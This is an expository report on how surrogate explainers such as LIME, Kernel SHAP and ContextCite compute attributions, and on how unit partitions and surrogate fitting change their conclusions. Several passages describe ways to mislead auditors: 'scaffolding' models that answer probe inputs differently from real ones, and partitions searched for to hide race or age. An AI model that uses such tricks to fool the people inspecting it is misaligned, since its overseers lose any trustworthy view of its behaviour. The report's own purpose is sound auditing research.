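# Can a model that detects probing mislead surrogate-based explanations?

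## What is a surrogate-based explanation, and how is it computed?

A surrogate-based explanation estimates which parts of an input mattered to a machine-learning model's output, using only the model's responses. A program called the explainer makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each copy, and fits a much simpler formula, the surrogate, to the results. The surrogate is usually a weighted sum with one weight for each part of the input, and these weights are the explanation. A large positive weight means that the part's presence raised the output.

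People use these methods because most modern models are too complicated to inspect directly. A bank may want to know whether an applicant's age led to a refused loan, or a doctor which symptoms led a program to predict flu. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the best-known explainer, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. In one experiment, they deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be relying on. After the students saw LIME's explanations for the same pictures, three still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

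However, the explainer computes the weights from the model's responses to inputs it generates itself. The weights can be informative about real cases if the model treats these inputs much as it treats real ones. If it treats them differently, by accident or by design, the weights can accurately describe its behaviour on the generated inputs but misrepresent its behaviour on real ones. Whether that happens, and whether anyone can tell, depends on the details of the procedure.

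### The four steps

The explainer first divides the input into units, the pieces it will switch on and off. This division is called the partition. In a table of data, a unit is usually a column, such as age or income. In a photograph, it is often a "super-pixel", a connected patch of similar pixels, and in a text it may be a word or a sentence. Units do not have to match the quantities the model computes with. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a text classifier may work on word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that no reader could interpret, while the explainer uses only the presence or absence of words. The choice of partition can change the conclusion, because merging two units changes what the surrogate can express.

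Next the explainer creates perturbed inputs, which are versions of the input with some units removed. It records each one as a string of ones and zeros, with 1 for a unit that is present and 0 for one that is absent. The explainer can simply delete a sentence from a text, but when it removes a patch of an image, it has to fill the gap with something, called the replacement value. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) lists the common choices for images: black, a blurred version of the patch, or the patch's average colour. For a column in a table, the explainer may use an average or a value from another row.

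The third step is to run the model on each perturbed input and record a number, such as the probability it gives to "wolf". An input with *M* units has 2 to the power *M* versions, which is more than a million for 20 units, so in practice the explainer samples some of them at random. The explainer needs no access to the inside of the model, which is what "model-agnostic" means in LIME's name and a large part of why the method is useful to outsiders.

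Finally the explainer fits the surrogate. In the usual linear case it has the form

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \phi_1 z'_1 + \phi_2 z'_2 + \dots + \phi_M z'_M$$

where each $z'_i$ is 1 or 0 according to whether unit *i* is present. The coefficient $\phi_i$ is the attribution of unit *i*, its importance score, and $\phi_0$ is a baseline.

Many explanation methods fit this description. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) brought 26 of them into one framework, which classifies methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they explain and how they summarise each feature's influence. *bLIMEy* (2019) treats surrogate explainers as sets of interchangeable modules, and a later survey, *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), sorts LIME's many variants by the step they modify. Some variants replace the weighted sum with a decision tree, but the linear surrogate remains the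 standard case, and LIME, SHAP and ContextCite all use it.

### LIME's objective

"Fitting" here means choosing the surrogate whose predictions come closest to the model's responses. LIME's definition of closest is a weighted least-squares objective:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The real input is *x* and the model is *f*. Each perturbed input appears twice, as the altered text or image *z* that goes into the model and as the string of ones and zeros *z′* that goes into the surrogate *g*. The squared bracket is the surrogate's error on that perturbed input. LIME multiplies each error by a weight $\pi_x(z)$, adds up the results, and picks the surrogate in the permitted family *G* with the smallest total.

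The weight makes the explanation local. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to $\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where *D* measures how far the perturbed input lies from the real one (cosine distance for text, Euclidean distance for images) and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. For text, a perturbed input counts for less the more words it has lost. They chose this form by judgement, and a different choice can produce different attributions from the same model responses.

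The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. An explanation with 500 non-zero weights would not help a reader, so LIME allows at most *K* of them. Finding the best set of *K* units exactly is intractable, so LIME selects *K* units with the lasso, a form of regression that drives small coefficients to exactly zero, and then refits their weights by least squares.

Ribeiro and colleagues noted two limits. First, the chosen units may be unable to express some of the model's behaviour. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", for example, no list of present and absent patches can explain why. Second, if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no linear surrogate that describes it well. For the second problem, they suggested measuring the surrogate's error on the perturbed inputs and showing it to the user.

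### Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

LIME lets the designer choose the weights. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposes a principled choice based on cooperative game theory. The resulting method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), is the most widely adopted implementation of the Shapley framework, according to *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025).

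Lloyd Shapley's problem, in 1953, was how to divide a joint payoff among players who had earned it together. Here the players are the units and the payoff is the model's output. Write *v(S)* for the model's response when only the units in the set *S* are present. The Shapley value of unit *i*, among *M* units forming the set *F*, is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

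The term in square brackets is the amount unit *i* adds when it joins the units already in *S*. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i* when the units arrive one at a time in random order (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). So the Shapley value is the average amount a unit adds on arrival, over all possible orders.

Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only explanation of the additive form above that has all three of the following properties. The baseline and the attributions add up to the model's output on the real input. A unit that was missing from the original input gets zero attribution. If the model changes so that a unit contributes at least as much as before, whatever other units are present, its attribution does not go down. The proof takes *v* as given, but *v* depends on what "absent" means. Lundberg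 and Lee define *v* as the model's expected output given the units that are present. To compute it, they usually assume that the units are independent, which lets the explainer fill in absent units with values from other rows of data. Sarpong and Commey note that when the columns are correlated, this method and the conditional expectation give different Shapley values.

The formula calls for the model's response to every subset, which is out of reach for more than about 20 units. Kernel SHAP avoids this by turning the calculation into a regression of LIME's kind. It drops the complexity penalty and gives a perturbed input with $|z'|$ units present the weight

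$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

With these weights, a least-squares fit over all perturbed inputs gives the exact Shapley values, and a fit over a sample of those inputs estimates them. The idea of recovering Shapley values by regression predates SHAP. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) traces it to a 1988 theorem by Charnes and co-workers.

Unlike LIME's weights, these treat inputs with nearly everything removed the same as inputs that are nearly intact. With ten units, a perturbed input that keeps one or nine units gets weight 0.1, while one that keeps five gets about 0.0014. When an input keeps no units or all of them, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. In practice, this means the surrogate must match the model exactly on the empty input and on the original one.

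### ContextCite: the same steps on a language model

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to language models to find which parts of the context led to a given statement in the model's answer. The context is the documents or search results that a system gives the model along with the user's query.

ContextCite uses sentences as its units and finds them with a standard text-processing tool. To make a perturbed input, it keeps each sentence independently with probability one half and joins the ones it keeps. It then computes the probability that the model would have produced its original answer from the shortened context, without having the model write a new answer. An explainer of this type therefore needs the model's word-by-word probabilities as well as its text.

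A linear formula can produce any value, so ContextCite converts each probability *p*, which must lie between 0 and 1, to log-odds, log(*p*/(1−*p*)), which have no such limits. It then fits a linear surrogate with the lasso, weighting every perturbed input equally. The lasso suits the problem because answers tend to depend on few sentences. Ordinary regression would need at least as many responses as coefficients, but with a sparse surrogate the number required grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter and only logarithmically with the length of the context. In one example, the context for an answer about the weather in Antarctica had 98 sentences, and 32 perturbed inputs were enough for a surrogate that tracked the model's responses well. Two sentences accounted for nearly all of the effect.

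With 32 perturbed inputs per answer, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives tested, including the model's attention weights and measures of textual similarity. These tests used three standard datasets of questions and news summaries and two small open models. ContextCite also ranked planted malicious instructions as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time, though the hand-written part of that test contained only 20 prompts. *Tokengeist* (2026) has since extended the method to the long conversations of AI agents, using 64 passes through the model for each attribution.

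Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected that a linear surrogate may fit badly when several sentences carry the same fact, because deleting any one of them changes little. They also expected that if the model already knows a fact from its training, the sentence that states it can get a score near zero even though it supports the answer. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested something close to this second case, by checking whether ContextCite's scores could tell answers that came from the context from answers that came from the model's stored knowledge. On the open model Qwen2.5-7B, the result was 0.507, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The uncertainty is wide (0.413 to 0.605) and the figure is for a single model, but even the top of that range would be a weak result. The paper's explanation is that deletion measures something other than the source of the answer, because removing a passage takes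 support away from every candidate answer at once.

### A worked example

Three units are few enough to do everything by hand. Take an invented prompt that asks a language model on which day a meeting will take place. Part *a* states that the meeting is the day after the deadline. Part *b* gives the deadline as Thursday. Part *c* mentions that the team usually meets on Fridays. The model's score is the probability it gives to "Friday", and suppose that it follows the rule

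score = 0.1 + 0.6*ab* + 0.2*c*

with each letter equal to 1 if the part is present and 0 if it is absent. The product *ab* is 1 only when both parts are there, which makes sense, since neither the deadline nor the "day after" is any help without the other. There are eight versions of the prompt. The table also gives the predictions of the best linear surrogate when all eight versions count equally.

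| *a* | *b* | *c* | Model's response | Surrogate's prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.05 | +0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.55 | +0.15 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.15 | +0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | +0.15 |

Because every combination occurs exactly once, each coefficient is the difference between two averages. The four responses with *a* present average 0.5 and the four without it average 0.2, so the coefficient of *a* is 0.3. By symmetry, the coefficient of *b* is also 0.3. For *c*, the averages are 0.45 and 0.25, so the coefficient is 0.2. The intercept is −0.05, and the surrogate is −0.05 + 0.3*a* + 0.3*b* + 0.2*c*.

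R-squared measures the fit as the share of the variation in the responses that the surrogate accounts for. The surrogate's eight squared errors add up to 0.18, and the squared distances of the responses from their average of 0.35 add up to 0.62. R-squared is therefore 1 − 0.18/0.62, or about 0.71.

A weighted sum cannot represent a "both or neither" rule, so the attributions hide the rule even though they look sensible. Adding *a* to an empty prompt does not change the score, while removing *a* from the full prompt lowers it by 0.6, from 0.9 to 0.3. The attribution of 0.3 for *a* is the average of these two effects.

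Shapley values split the credit in the same way. Part *a* adds 0.6 when it comes after *b*, as it does in half of the possible orders, and nothing otherwise, so its average is 0.3. The baseline changes to 0.1, the response to the empty prompt, and the total is now exactly 0.9. Covert and colleagues show that the equally weighted fit produces the Banzhaf value, a different quantity from game theory. The two sets of attributions match here because no more than two parts interact, but they would differ if three parts worked together.

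A simpler method, the leave-one-out score, needs no surrogate. It measures how much the model's response changes when a single unit is removed from the full input. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) measures this change in log-probabilities, but plain probabilities are enough here. In the example, the scores are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. Each correctly gives the effect of removing that part alone, but together they add up to 1.4, while the whole prompt raised the probability by only 0.8. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) favour leave-one-out scores partly because surrogates have no formal guarantee of accuracy for modern models and can fail when pieces of context interact, as *a* and *b* do. Their own algorithm has a guarantee, provided the model's response varies smoothly enough as units are gradually removed. It also needs to compute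 gradients through the model, so people who can only send inputs and read outputs can't use it.

### Local fidelity and faithfulness

The 0.71 measures local fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate matches the model's responses on the perturbed inputs. Local fidelity is the standard quality check. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) defines fidelity as how well the surrogate and model agree on the data generated around the input. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which explains forecasts for energy systems, averages R-squared over its test cases. Both papers treat a high value as a sign that the explanation represents the model's behaviour well.

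That last step needs an extra assumption. Users normally want faithfulness, meaning that the attributions reflect what drives the model's output on real inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, because a simple explanation of a complex model will never be perfectly faithful. Much of the literature uses "fidelity" and "faithfulness" loosely, and Ribeiro and colleagues use "locally faithful" for what this report calls local fidelity. The difference is easy to miss as long as the model applies one rule everywhere.

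Suppose a second model treats complete and incomplete prompts differently. Given a complete prompt, it returns 0.9 or 0.1 depending only on the content of part *a*. Given a prompt with anything missing, it returns 0.9 if *c* is present and 0.1 if it is not. When the explainer is run on a complete prompt that scores 0.9, all eight responses fall exactly on the line 0.1 + 0.8*c*. The surrogate therefore has an R-squared of 1 and attributes the whole effect to *c* and none to *a*, even though the model's output on complete prompts depends only on *a*. Researchers have built classifiers that work this way and call the method scaffolding.

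The eight responses could not have exposed the second model, because seven of them come from perturbed inputs and only one from the real prompt. Many tests described as faithfulness tests would not expose it either. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) summarises the usual ones for context attribution, which either delete the top-scoring units and measure the fall in the answer's probability, or check whether the scores predict the effect of further random deletions. Both use more perturbed inputs, and the second model would pass because deleting *c* does lower its score from 0.9 to 0.1.

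A stronger test uses models whose workings are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees that could use at most ten words for any one review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of the words those models relied on. This is good evidence that the method can work, but the models were small and simple, and none had a separate rule for incomplete text.

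In larger problems, the real input accounts for an even smaller share of the responses than one in eight. Tan and colleagues treated images from ImageNet, a standard image collection, as vectors of pixel values and found that the average distance between LIME's perturbed images and the original photograph was about 0.7 times the length of the original's vector. ContextCite draws its perturbed inputs at random, and with 98 sentences the chance that any of 32 draws keeps them all is about 1 in 10²⁸. Its surrogate is therefore fitted entirely to the model's responses to documents with roughly half of their sentences missing.

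## How much does the choice of partition change the conclusion?

An explainer gives one score to each unit and none to anything smaller, so the choice of partition limits what the explanation can show. The meeting prompt from the worked example illustrates this because the units can change while the model's rule stays the same.

### Merging units in the worked example

The rule is still 0.1 + 0.6*ab* + 0.2*c*, where *a* and *b* together supply the deadline reasoning and *c* supplies the team's Friday habit. An explainer could just as well treat two of these parts as one unit, keeping or deleting them together. The table gives the best linear surrogate for four partitions, weighting every version of the prompt equally.

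| Partition | Attributions | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* and *c* separate | *a* 0.3, *b* 0.3, *c* 0.2 | 0.71 |
| *a* merged with *b* | pair 0.6, *c* 0.2 | 1 |
| *b* merged with *c* | *a* 0.3, pair 0.5 | 0.79 |
| everything in one unit | whole prompt 0.8 | 1 |

Merging *a* with *b* leaves four versions of the prompt, with responses of 0.1 (nothing present), 0.7 (the pair), 0.3 (*c*) and 0.9 (everything). The linear model 0.1 + 0.6(pair) + 0.2*c* fits all four exactly, because the explainer no longer separates *a* from *b*.

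Merging *b* with *c* also leaves four versions, and the responses are 0.1 (nothing), 0.1 (*a*), 0.3 (the pair) and 0.9 (everything). Part *a* still gets 0.3. The responses average 0.6 with the pair and 0.1 without it, so the pair gets 0.5. That 0.5 combines *b*'s share of the deadline reasoning with the whole effect of the Friday habit, so a reader can no longer tell whether the model worked the answer out or relied on the habit.

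R-squared does not help in choosing between these partitions. The merger that loses *c* fits better than the three separate units, 0.79 against 0.71. A single unit containing the whole prompt fits perfectly, because a line can always pass through two points, but it shows only that the prompt raised the probability by 0.8.

Shapley values give the same attributions in all four rows. In this example, a merged unit's score is the sum of its parts' scores, but that isn't always true. Suppose a different model adds 0.6 only when three sentences are all present. If the explainer treats each sentence as a separate unit, each gets a Shapley value of 0.2. If it merges two of them, the third gets 0.3, although neither that sentence nor the model has changed. A unit's score can therefore depend on how the explainer divides the rest of the input.

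Merging can also make an influence disappear. If one clause of a sentence raises the score by 0.4 and another lowers it by 0.4, the sentence as a whole has a measured influence of zero.

### Scanned documents

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) is the most detailed recent test of this on a real model. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues used LIME to explain one image classifier with nine different partitions. The classifier sorts scanned pages into 16 types and learned from RVL-CDIP, a standard collection of 400,000 greyscale scans. The explanations covered invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and are often confused by the model. The researchers kept LIME's other settings fixed, with black as the replacement value and no limit on the number of non-zero weights.

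Two of the partitions come from standard superpixel methods, Quickshift and SLIC. The study calls the other seven document-aware. One uses only the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text. Another lays a plain 4 × 4 grid over the page. The remaining five keep the text boxes whole and divide the rest of the page with grids ranging from a single cell to 30 × 10.

Consistency in the table is the average rank correlation between repeated runs on the same page, so 1 means that every run ranks the units in the same order. The insertion test starts from a masked page, restores the units from the highest score down, and records how quickly the model's confidence returns. The deletion test masks the units in the same order and records how long the confidence lasts. A good explanation has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

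| Partition | Consistency | R-squared | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one unit | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
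| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes and 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Text boxes alone did best on insertion and deletion, and came second on consistency and R-squared. Telnoff and colleagues conclude that units should follow the structure of a document. Their results support this only in part, because the most consistent partition was the plain 4 × 4 grid, which ignores page content, and the three finest document-aware partitions were less consistent than SLIC. Consistency fell as the number of units rose, as expected, since the surrogate then has more coefficients to estimate from the same number of model responses. Some of the text boxes' advantage probably comes from having few units.

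The partition with the highest R-squared, 0.571, also had the worst deletion score and the second-worst insertion score. It differs from the text-box partition only in having one extra unit for everything outside the boxes. As in the worked example, but now with a trained network, a good fit doesn't mean that the units were well chosen. The insertion and deletion scores aren't an independent check either, because the test masks and restores the same units that the explainer used.

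A further check on 60 pages is more informative because it concerns a known fault in the collection. Many RVL-CDIP pages carry an identification code that gives away the document type. According to earlier work that Telnoff and colleagues cite, models rely on these codes for 25% to 50% of their predictions, and their accuracy drops substantially when the codes are covered. An explanation of such a model's predictions should therefore reveal its reliance on the codes.

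With text boxes as units, LIME ranked the code first on 15 of the 60 pages. With SLIC superpixels, it ranked the code in the top five on only 5 of those 15. On the other ten, the code's average rank was about 39, and on one page it ranked 71st, so an analyst reading only the top of the list would have missed it. The problem is where the superpixel boundaries fall. On one of the pages shown, SLIC had merged the small code with the background around it. The study instead attributes the problem to coarse superpixels, but the page where the code ranked 71st must have had at least 71 of them.

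The check is small. It looks only at how SLIC ranked the code on the 15 pages where text boxes ranked it first, so it doesn't count pages where SLIC found the code and text boxes missed it. It also doesn't mask the code on those 15 pages to confirm that the prediction changes. Even so, the two partitions gave opposite impressions of whether the same model, on the same pages, used a shortcut.

### Photographs and artificial images

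Researchers had raised the issue before. Telnoff and colleagues mention a 2019 case study of superpixels on biological images. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set a network's weights by hand to count pixels of particular colours, so they knew exactly which pixels mattered. They then scored LIME on how well its attributions matched those pixels, with 0.5 as the pass mark. LIME failed with superpixels from Felzenszwalb, a standard method. With Quickshift it passed at 0.5 but would have failed at 0.6, and with SAM, a neural network trained to outline objects, it passed at both. The images consisted of patches of uniform colour, which probably suit SAM better than most photographs would.

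*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) provides the best evidence from real photographs on whether the partition matters more than the choice of explainer. Pihlgren and Främling separated the steps of several image explainers and tested over 300 combinations on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. Their score is the model's average confidence when the least important pixels are removed first, minus its average confidence when the most important are removed first, so higher is better. They kept the number of units close to 49, so the effect of the partition's structure is not mixed with the effect of the number of units, as it is in the document study.

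With a square grid, LIME scored 15.0, SHAP 14.6, and two simpler methods 14.9 and 15.8. With SLIC superpixels, the same four methods scored between 17.1 and 18.0. Changing the partition therefore changed the scores by 2.2 to 2.9 points, while changing the formula that turns responses into attributions changed them by at most 1.2. (The number of perturbed inputs and the way the explainer draws them made a larger difference than either.) Pihlgren and Främling point out that this casts doubt on studies that compare complete explainers, since a method may outperform others because of the partition it came with.

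SLIC beat a grid on photographs, but on scanned documents a 4 × 4 grid beat SLIC on every metric except deletion. The document grid also had far fewer units, so image type may not be the only reason the results differ. Still, they give no reason to expect one partition to be best for every kind of image.

### Ages and races in census data

Even in a table with named columns, which seem to settle the units, someone has to choose how to record the values. Age can be entered as a number or as a range such as "under 50", and a survey can record eight racial categories or two.

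Hwang and colleagues explain the effect on SHAP with a loan applicant called Ann, who is 30 in a dataset of four people aged 30, 40, 40 and 50. SHAP measures the importance of Ann's age by replacing it with other people's ages. With exact ages, every replacement changes the value. With the ranges "under 50" and "50 and above", two of the other three people share Ann's range, so most replacements leave the value unchanged and her age looks unimportant.

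Their experiments used two sets of Virginia census records, one for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 and one for predicting public health insurance coverage. Grouping ages into ranges moved age by as many as 20 places in the ranking of features. An eight-column table can produce a ranking that long because they turned each category of a column such as occupation into its own column. When age had ranked first, it often fell three to five places.

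However, the researchers got these figures by training a new classifier for each way of recording age. A classifier trained only on five age ranges may really depend less on age, in which case the lower ranking is correct. This part of the study shows that data preparation changes models, but it can't show that SHAP gives different accounts of the same model.

To test that, they also ran experiments meant to keep the classifier fixed. For one person in the income data, replacing exact ages with 12 ranges moved age from first to fifth in the attribution ranking. A search procedure then tried 300 sets of boundaries to push age as far down the ranking as possible. The attributions had to add up to the model's actual decision at least as often as they would with equal-width ranges. In the income data, they added up for 89% of people with two ranges and 95% with seven.

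For race, they merged categories by hand. In the insurance data, putting White and Black people in one category, and Asian people and everyone else in another, brought the importance of race close to zero, while 98% of explanations still matched the decision. A merged category cannot show a difference between the groups inside it, just as the merged unit in the meeting prompt could not show *c*. It is less certain that the model was the same throughout. The paper describes the classifier as fixed in these experiments, but its formal definition of the attack has the classifier trained on the altered data.

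In a later, stricter study, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained one random forest on census data, froze it, and confirmed afterwards that it had not changed. Patel ran the records of the same 120 people through the forest with their exact ages and with ages rounded to 3, 5 or 10 ranges, which either were equally wide or held equal numbers of people. For comparison, Patel also measured how much rerunning the explainer on the exact ages changed the attributions.

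Kernel SHAP's score for age moved by more than this in all six conditions, with a median change 2.4 to 59 times as large. LIME's score did so in only two, both with three ranges. The model's decisions changed for only 0.8% to 5.8% of people. LIME's R-squared, the usual quality check, stayed between 0.543 and 0.545, so it would not have revealed the change. The ranking of features barely moved either, and the top three typically stayed the same. Someone who read the explanation only as a shortlist, ignoring the sizes of the scores, would therefore have missed that age had gained or lost weight.

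Patel also proved that, for Kernel SHAP, explaining the frozen model with a rounding step in front of it is identical to explaining the original model for a person whose age has been rounded, compared with other people whose ages have been rounded. This is because rounding the age before or after Kernel SHAP fills in columns from someone else produces the same row. In one condition, the model received an age of 67 for everyone between 44 and 90. Describing these results as "same model, different explanation" is therefore only half true, since the weights were fixed but the input changed. LIME has no such exact equivalence, because it draws its perturbed inputs on the original scale.

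Three situations look similar in a report. Merging sentences changes the explainer's units, but the model still receives the full original prompt. Rounding ages changes what a fixed model receives, and retraining on rounded ages changes the model itself. Only when sentences are merged can the change in the explanation come entirely from the explainer's units.

The results of the two census studies differ less than their headlines suggest. Hwang and colleagues got their largest changes by retraining or by searching for boundaries that would hide age, while Patel used routine ranges not designed to mislead. Routine rounding seems to change the sizes of the scores more than their order, though this evidence comes from one forest and one dataset. A provider who wants a particular order can still search for a partition that produces it.

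### Words, sentences and passages

Text can be divided in more ways than a table, since a unit could be a word, a phrase, a sentence or an entire document. The number of perturbed inputs required often determines the choice. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME to prompts of about 15 to 24 sentences and uses at most 1,000 perturbed inputs. Even a 15-sentence prompt has 32,768 possible versions, and 1,000 inputs would cover a far smaller share if the prompt were divided into words.

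*Tokengeist* compared word and sentence partitions and found that the better choice depended on the attribution method. Averaging the model's attention worked better with sentences, because attention tends to concentrate on punctuation and averaging over a whole sentence evens this out. Another method, AttnTrace, worked better with words but took too long to run that way. The paper used sentences throughout.

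Units smaller than a sentence can reveal reasoning that whole sentences obscure. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets people cut a text by hand and then runs Kernel SHAP on the pieces. In the paper's example, GPT-4o-mini declines to recommend a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare to a customer who won't eat raw meat. With sentences as units, the two highest-scoring sentences contained the relevant facts along with other material. The user then isolated phrases such as "signature and only dish", which scored highly, and the tool's measure of fidelity rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

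This is useful for exploration but weak as confirmation, because the user had already seen one explanation and drew the new boundaries around a particular line of reasoning. The fidelity measure, which is not R-squared, tracks how quickly the model's answer changes as the top units are removed, with progress counted in words removed. Some of the rise in fidelity is also to be expected, since removing a phrase without the padding around it changes the answer after fewer words.

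In a follow-up, four machine-learning practitioners were asked which of three explanations was most helpful, and 64% of the time they picked the one that used a hand-made partition. They were judging how well the explanation informed them, not whether it was correct.

The main automatic alternative is to score paragraphs or sentences first and then divide the most important ones into phrases or words, as *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* does (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024). This keeps the number of model queries manageable for long texts. But Boyle and colleagues object that it can miss important pieces inside a unit that didn't score highly at the start. In the extreme case, the sentence with two opposing clauses, one worth 0.4 and the other −0.4, scores zero, so the procedure never divides it.

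The size of the units can even affect comparisons between models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) examines when an open model can stand in for a closed one. It compares 11 language models on yes-or-no reading questions by deleting one piece of the prompt at a time and checking whether the same deletions shift different models' answers. The median squared correlation between two models' attributions was 0.451 when the pieces were sentences and 0.168 when they were single words, although the agreement between the models' answers was the same in both cases, at about 0.72. Two models can therefore seem to rely on similar evidence when an auditor deletes sentences, but on quite different evidence when the auditor deletes words.

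*Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) found a similar reversal in a related task, where models cite the passages that support their own answers. When the citable unit was a single sentence, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.536, beating two much larger models that scored 0.398 and 0.393. With larger units, the larger models scored 0.677 and 0.694, and the small one scored 0.547. Although this task involves no surrogate, a benchmark of surrogate-based explanations can also rank models in the wrong order if it uses only one unit size.

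Repetition causes a different problem. Suppose the meeting prompt gave the complete deadline reasoning in both *a* and *b*, so that either was enough. The rule would then add 0.6 when at least one of them is present. The best linear surrogate would still give 0.3 to each and 0.2 to *c*, with an R-squared of 0.71, exactly as when both parts were necessary. Only the baseline would differ. Merging *a* and *b* gives 0.6 in both cases. The weights from either partition therefore can't show whether both parts were necessary or either was enough. Removing one part from the full prompt would show this, because the score drops by 0.6 if both are necessary and doesn't change if one is enough.

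*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a serious problem for long contexts, which often repeat instructions and facts. The paper divides the context into whole passages, dialogue turns or tool outputs, and proposes crediting each unit only with the information that the rest of the context doesn't supply. This stops repetition from inflating a unit's importance, but the paper also proves that two exact copies of an instruction both receive zero, even if the model was following it. An auditor looking for an injected command would do better to merge the copies and score them as one unit.

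### Does a partition suited to the domain solve the problem?

One could take this as an argument for choosing good units, such as text boxes in documents, phrases in sentences, and words in speech. The evidence for that goes beyond the document study. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found that, for tasks that depend on words, removing whole words from a recording gave much more reliable attributions than removing fine slices of sound and adding up their scores afterwards.

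But someone has to know in advance what kind of feature the partition should isolate. Text boxes exposed the identification codes because the codes are text. If the classifier had relied on a stain, a logo or the shade of the paper, a partition made only of text boxes would have had no unit for it. The researchers also knew about the codes beforehand, so they could look for them in the rankings. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model lacks that knowledge, and a partition based on people's idea of the domain is likely to leave out the shortcuts nobody thought of, which are the ones that most need finding.

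The auditor may not control the partition. Hwang and colleagues imagine an audit in which the provider prepares the data and gives the auditor a finished table, with race categories already merged or ages already grouped into ranges. No explainer can recover distinctions missing from that table. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits cover data preparation as well as the model, which would mean asking for the original columns and the code that transforms them.

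An auditor who has a choice should base the partition on the question and fix it before seeing any attributions. If the question is whether a loan model uses race, race needs its own unit, with the same categories that the model receives. The explanation is then worth repeating with at least one coarser partition and one drawn differently. Using both text boxes and superpixels would have flagged most of the 15 pages that had a decisive code, because the two rankings conflicted. Agreement between partitions is weaker evidence than conflict, since both may have missed the same thing. When a merged unit matters, the auditor can delete its parts from the full input one at a time and then together, which shows whether they have opposing effects or repeat each other.

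The report should give the method that produced the units, the number of units, and any parts of the input that belonged to no unit. For tabular data, it should also list every transformation applied to the original values before they reached the model, and state whether the model was retrained after each one. Scores from different partitions should not be ranked together or averaged, because a score of 0.5 for a pair of sentences and a score of 0.3 for a single sentence measure different things.

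## How much does the fitting of the surrogate change the conclusion?

After fixing the units, the analyst still has to choose how many perturbed inputs to use, how much weight to give each one, whether to penalise large coefficients, and what kind of formula to fit. These choices can change an explanation as much as the choice of units can. In the meeting prompt, changing only the weights doubles the scores of *a* and *b*.

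### Weighting near and far inputs

The model's rule is still 0.1 + 0.6*ab* + 0.2*c*. A linear surrogate fitted to all eight versions of the prompt, weighted equally, gives *a*, *b* and *c* scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. If it is fitted only to the intact prompt and the three versions with a single part missing, it has four coefficients, including the baseline, for four responses, so it fits them exactly. The scores become 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, the same as the leave-one-out scores.

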